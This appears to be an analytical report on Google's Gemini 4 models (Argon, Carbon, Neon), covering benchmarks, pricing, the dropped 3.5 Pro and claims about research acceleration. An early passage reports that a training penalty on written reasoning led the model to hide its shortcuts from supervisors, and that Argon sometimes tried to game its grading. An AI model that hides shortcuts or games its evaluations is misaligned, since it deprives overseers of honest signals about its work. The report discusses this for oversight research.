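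These findings address a better question than the 3.7 card, in which Google judged 3.7 Flash mainly by whether it could carry out research without help. In October Google looked at whether research as a whole was moving faster, which is what the acceleration level is about. The two findings are compatible, since automating parts of a project speeds up the whole only as far as the remaining human work allows.

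They fit less well with Kavukcuoglu's remarks less than seven weeks later, when he credited advances in RSI for Gemini's faster releases. AI might have helped Google release models more often without making its research significantly faster. If not, either the situation changed quickly after October or Kavukcuoglu was speaking loosely. Google counts its own progress as evidence for the acceleration level, so a statement like this from the head of the laboratory should lead it to look at that level again.

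The Argon report's sections on CBRN, cyber and manipulation each include independent external testing, but its section on the risks of automated research lists only a threat model and Google's two findings. An outside check would help, though testing a released model would not be enough. Outsiders would need records of how fast Google's research had moved and what the agents had contributed. METR had comparable records when it examined Anthropic.

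Google also reported a mistake that matters for overseeing such loops. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Afterwards, the model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by reading the reasoning would have thought the model had improved.

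For this reason, Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. But in a research loop, an agent that adjusts the scoring rules could introduce such a penalty by accident, which would reward models for hiding shortcuts from their human supervisors. Dragan and Popa report that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, but in rare cases during training it did try to game its grading.

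## Gemini 4 Argon, the large model that came next

On July 21, 2026, Google disclosed that it had started pretraining Gemini 4. It announced the first model of that generation, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30 and made it generally available on October 13, 40 days after Fortune's article about the missing large model.

Outsiders had expected a longer wait. In July, 9to5Google predicted from past releases that Gemini 4 would arrive in November or December. The forecasting company FutureSearch put its median date for the general release of the flagship Gemini 4 at June 15, 2027. It gave only a 10% chance of a release before March 15, which was still five months after the actual release.

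FutureSearch took July 21 as the start of pretraining, but Google had said only that the run was under way. If the run began weeks earlier, Google's pace was less remarkable than it looks. Google had also assigned more people to the work. Cai reported in August that Brin had spent recent months urging key AI staff to commit fully to Gemini, and dropping Gemini 3.5 Pro would have freed researchers and chips. AI agents may have helped too, but a company can finish a model sooner without them by concentrating its resources on it.

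Google released Argon in stages. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that a small group of trusted cybersecurity defenders got the model first and that paying subscribers would follow after more testing. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release process. Early access gives defenders a chance to repair their software before attackers can use the model. The defenders had 13 days before Kavukcuoglu opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

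### What became of Gemini 3.5 Pro

As Mills wrote, Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro. Artificial Analysis described Argon as Google's first proprietary model above the Flash class in more than seven months.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Google had given up its plan to release 3.5 Pro, according to *谷歌发布旗舰AI模型Gemini 4 Argon 内部质疑编程实战表现* (2026), an account of the report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A second Chinese account, 鲍's *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*, adds that the model had missed internal goals, which agrees with what Bloomberg's sources said in July about its coding.

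Google has not publicly explained the decision. In its reply to Bloomberg, it noted that its last Pro model dated from February but said its AI products had kept growing since then. It did not say what went wrong with the model.

It is also unclear when Google gave up on 3.5 Pro. In mid-August, *谷歌AI急了！从创始人下场督战到DeepMind大洗牌，Gemini能否实现突围？* (2026), a summary of media reports by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, said Google had postponed its new flagship by two months, to August. Google's website still listed 3.5 Pro as "coming soon" on September 3. Either Google abandoned the model in the four weeks before it announced Argon, or it had already done so and left the notice up.

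Argon was almost certainly not 3.5 Pro under another name. Google's staff were already using 3.5 Pro in May, and Pichai said in July that the next generation needed a much larger base model. Google may well have reused 3.5 Pro's training data, practice tasks and scoring programs for Gemini 4, since none of these depend on a particular base model, but this is a guess based on how laboratories usually operate.

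The abandoned model may have been expensive. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, estimated that a single training run for a frontier model can cost up to $400 million in computing, excluding researchers' salaries. His estimate is an upper limit for the industry, not 3.5 Pro specifically. If Google built 3.5 Pro on an existing Gemini 3 base, it would have spent much less.

### Level with GPT-6 Astra

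Artificial Analysis tested Argon before its general release and gave it 53 points on the Intelligence Index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That score placed Google among the top three laboratories, up from seventh at the beginning of September.

| Measure | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (v4.3) | 53 | 53 | 52 |
| Cost per task | $1.99 at launch discount, $3.98 without | $3.26 | About $0.74 |
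| Output tokens per task | 62,000 | 27,000 | – |
| AA-Omniscience, correct answers | 50% | 63% | – |
| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | 15% | 51% | 54% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57% | 59% | – |

Argon scored 12 points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google had released four weeks earlier. Google's research cannot have changed much in that time, so the gap in September came largely from the lack of a large model, and less from a general inability to train good models.

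Argon used 2.3 times as many tokens per task as Astra to reach the same score, and it was cheaper only because Google charged less for each token. Without the launch discount, its cost per task would rise to about 1.2 times Astra's. According to Google's price list, the full price takes effect at the beginning of December, so the discount lasted about two months.

At the discounted price of $10 per million, the 62,000 output tokens cost $0.62, less than a third of the $1.99 bill. Most of the rest was presumably for input. Google discounts stored input by 95% on Argon, compared with 90% on 3.8 Flash, which makes long jobs noticeably cheaper.

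The comparison with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out a day before the Argon announcement, was more awkward for Google. Sol scored one point lower than Argon but cost about 37% as much per task, even after Google's discount on Argon. Google had sold Flash through the summer as the economical choice, but OpenAI now had the more economical model at the top of the market.

### Fewer wrong answers, and fewer right ones

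Argon's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, the Index's test of factual knowledge, was 15%, the lowest of any model with at least 45 points on the Index. This means that of the questions Argon failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 15% instead of declining to answer.

Out of 100 questions, Argon would answer 50 correctly, get about 7 or 8 wrong (50 × 0.15) and decline about 42. Astra would answer 63 correctly, get about 19 wrong (37 × 0.51) and decline about 18. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives Argon about 42 and Astra about 44, close to the overall scores of 42 and 43 that Artificial Analysis reported for this test.

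A customer's choice between them depends on how much harm an error would do. A lawyer checking citations would probably prefer the model that leaves 42 blanks to the one that invents 19 answers. Someone brainstorming quiz questions could tolerate a few mistakes and would want the model with more correct answers.

Argon's accuracy was also 5 points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which is surprising for a model with a much larger base. Some of the gap may be due to the questions Argon declined to answer. If it had guessed on those and got one in eight right, it would have matched the older model. To match Astra, it would have needed to get almost a third of them right, so Astra probably does have more factual knowledge.

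This caution helped Argon match Astra's overall score. With the weights Artificial Analysis used in September, Argon's lower accuracy reduced its Index score by 1.3 points relative to Astra (13 × 0.10), while its lower hallucination rate added 1.8 (36 × 0.05). Without those two parts of the Index, Argon would have been about half a point behind on the same weights. The difference is small, but it matters because the two models tied at 53.

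### Strong on agents, weaker on presentation

Gemini had been weak at agentic work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Argon scored 53 percentage points higher than 3.1 Pro Preview, and only Astra and two Claude models did better. Argon came first on AutomationBench-AA with 78%, 7 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Argon's results were more mixed on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. It met 65% of the listed requirements, the highest share Artificial Analysis had recorded. But judges rated its presentation well below the quality of its analysis, with Elo ratings of 1308 and 1576 respectively. Its overall rating was 1494.

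Artificial Analysis also tried a new feature of Google's API called Long Decode Continuation. It pauses a long response and resumes it in a follow-up call, so the connection does not time out while the model is still reasoning. Argon can produce up to a million tokens this way, about 16 times the limit of the Flash models. At full price, the output of a response that long would cost $20.

Google's own comparison was favourable to Argon. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit by a machine-run news site, counted 19 rows in the table Google published with the October release. Argon had the highest score on 13, tied on one and was behind on five. Google had measured Argon's score itself on ten of the 19. One of its headline claims, the Vals Index, had an outside result, but Argon led there by only 1.9 points over a model that Google had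 left off the chart.

### What employees said about using it

On September 30, the day Google announced Argon, Bloomberg reported that some employees were sceptical of the model. According to 凤凰网, Alphabet's shares lost the day's gains late in regular trading after the Bloomberg story, then rose about 1.7% after the launch, so the report seems to have appeared just before the announcement.

In *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*, Schoon (2026) summarised the complaint as a mismatch between Argon's benchmark scores and its performance in real use. People with direct knowledge of the work told Bloomberg that the model had trouble with some coding tasks. One of these people cited front-end design, which determines how an app or website looks and responds to users.

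Two people familiar with Argon thought it suffered from "benchmaxxing", in which engineers tune a model for standard tests and make it less useful for ordinary tasks. Edwin Chen, the founder of the AI start-up Surge AI, compared this to parents boasting about a child's SAT score, though he was talking about the industry in general, not Argon.

Google told Bloomberg that the claims about weak coding were inaccurate and pointed to remarks Kavukcuoglu had made a week earlier at a conference held by The Information. He said he had complete confidence in the team and no doubt that Google was at the frontier. Those remarks came before the report, so they could not address its details. Tulsee Doshi, who runs Gemini products at Google DeepMind, replied more directly, telling Axios that many Google employees were relying on Argon "for their hardest coding and research problems."

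Google employees disagreed about how Gemini 4 compared with its rivals. Some thought Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra were improving faster than Gemini and that Gemini 4, even at its best, would trail them in certain areas. Others thought Google had caught up. One employee who knew the model's development said people at the company generally agreed that Gemini 4 was at the frontier, and denied that it struggled with messy, real programming jobs.

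The independent tests support parts of both accounts. Argon's low presentation rating on AA-Briefcase fits the complaint about front-end design, since both concern how finished work looks to a person. But its first place on AutomationBench-AA is hard to reconcile with broad benchmaxxing, because Google could not have trained on that test's private tasks. Even without broad benchmaxxing, a model can be better at tasks with a clear pass mark than at work where taste matters, and the sceptics had probably noticed this difference.

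An outside evaluation by Andon Labs also raised questions about how Argon behaves in realistic situations, according to *Gemini 4 Argon relance le débat sur la fiabilité des benchmarks* (Nacer, 2026). Both this evaluation and the Bloomberg report came before the general release and describe the first weeks of a new model, which Google could still adjust.

One of Bloomberg's sources was more positive, praising Argon's work with several kinds of media, such as extracting data from video, and considering it competitive in security. The sources also described Gemini 4 as very large, which agrees with Pichai's July remarks. If Argon became popular, the cost of running it could reduce Alphabet's profit margins when the company was already spending heavily on data centres.

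### Whether the Flash methods carried over

In August, Google had promised to bring the algorithmic innovations in 3.7 Flash to future models. Argon was the first large model that could have used them, so it is a test of whether work on small models helped Google build a large one.

Some of Argon's results resemble those of the earlier Flash models. Gemini 3.7 Flash led AutomationBench-AA in August, and Argon led it in September. Google designed 3.8 Flash to do more work on each task, and Argon generated more than twice as many tokens as Astra. If Google developed a successful way of training agents over the summer, it probably used it in Argon, its flagship.

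But a larger base could have produced many of the same gains. Argon also differed from Flash in its pretraining, and probably in its data and in the amount of reinforcement learning. To separate these effects, Google would have to train two copies of Argon's base, one with the Flash methods and one without, which would be expensive at this scale.

The failure of 3.5 Pro is a reason to be cautious about assuming that Flash's methods transfer easily to larger models. If they did, 3.5 Pro should have benefited, because Flash was already improving quickly while Google was still trying to make 3.5 Pro good enough to sell. The methods may have needed the new base to work well, or they may have arrived too late for 3.5 Pro, since Flash's largest coding gains came in August.

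It is even less clear whether agentic loops like those behind 3.8 Flash helped train Argon. Kavukcuoglu introduced Argon as a model for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense", which describes its uses rather than its training. Given Brin's reported push for recursive self-improvement, Google probably tried such loops on its most important model, but that does not show how much they contributed.

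Doshi's statement that employees relied on Argon for research is also limited evidence. It shows that the model was useful inside Google but, without numbers, not how useful. More precise figures would also be hard to interpret. If agents were to submit a third more code changes after employees got a new model, some of the increase could come from splitting the same work into smaller pieces, and many of the changes might concern Gmail or Maps. Even if every change improved Gemini, the count would not show whether the next model could help more than this one.

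### Carbon, Neon and Google's position in December

Argon was Google's best generally available model for exactly four weeks. On October 28, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, announced Carbon, which Google called its strongest model, with an emphasis on cybersecurity and long tasks. HelenTech's *Google、新 AI モデル「Gemini 4 Carbon」を発表。現在は一部のサイバー防御担当者向け* (2026) reported that Carbon went first to selected cyber defenders, as Argon had. Kavukcuoglu announced its general release on November 10, 13 days after the first announcement, the same gap as for Argon.

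Gemini 4 Neon followed on November 18. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a cheaper way to get frontier-level results in coding and analysis. Neon costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to its entry in the software directory TrustList (*Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). That is a quarter less than Argon at full price and twice what 3.8 Flash will cost if its introductory discount ends as planned. This time, Google released the main model immediately and restricted only a separate security version to its Fairwind Program for trusted defenders.

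Two reports of Google's price claims for Neon give different figures. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026) repeats the company's claim that Neon finishes tasks three times as fast as Carbon at about 60% of the cost. AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026), a news summary, gives Google's figure for the default thinking level as 32% less than Carbon, or 68% of the cost. The figures may refer to different settings. Neon has four thinking levels, and customers who use the default should expect neither the best scores nor the highest bills.

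Neon, Google's middle model, scored 61 on the Intelligence Index at its "xhigh" thinking level and ranked third overall. The score cannot be compared with Argon's 53, because Artificial Analysis had moved to version 5 of the Index in October. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 57 on version 5. If Artificial Analysis was still using that version, Neon was 4 points ahead of Astra, which Google's flagship had only matched seven weeks earlier.

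Google also reported that Neon came first on AutomationBench, with 56.3%. In August, Kavukcuoglu had advertised a score of 30.4% for 3.7 Flash on a test of the same name. Customers could now buy an agent that completed nearly twice as many of these tasks, but Neon costs more than 3.7 Flash, so the increase does not measure how much Google's methods improved in three months. Neon also led tests of legal research and tax work, and came second on the Vals Index.

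By the time Neon came out, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra. Impress Watch's *「Gemini 4 Neon」公開 Carbonに次ぐ性能で他社最上位に迫る新モデル* (2026) described Neon as second to Carbon among Google's models and close to other companies' best. Neon was third on the Index, so at most two competing models ranked above Google's best, compared with nine in early September.

Google's new generation of models, released under new names, had therefore recovered most of the ground the company lost over the summer, but Neon had not put it in first place. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still the latest Pro model, although customers had been waiting for a new one since May.
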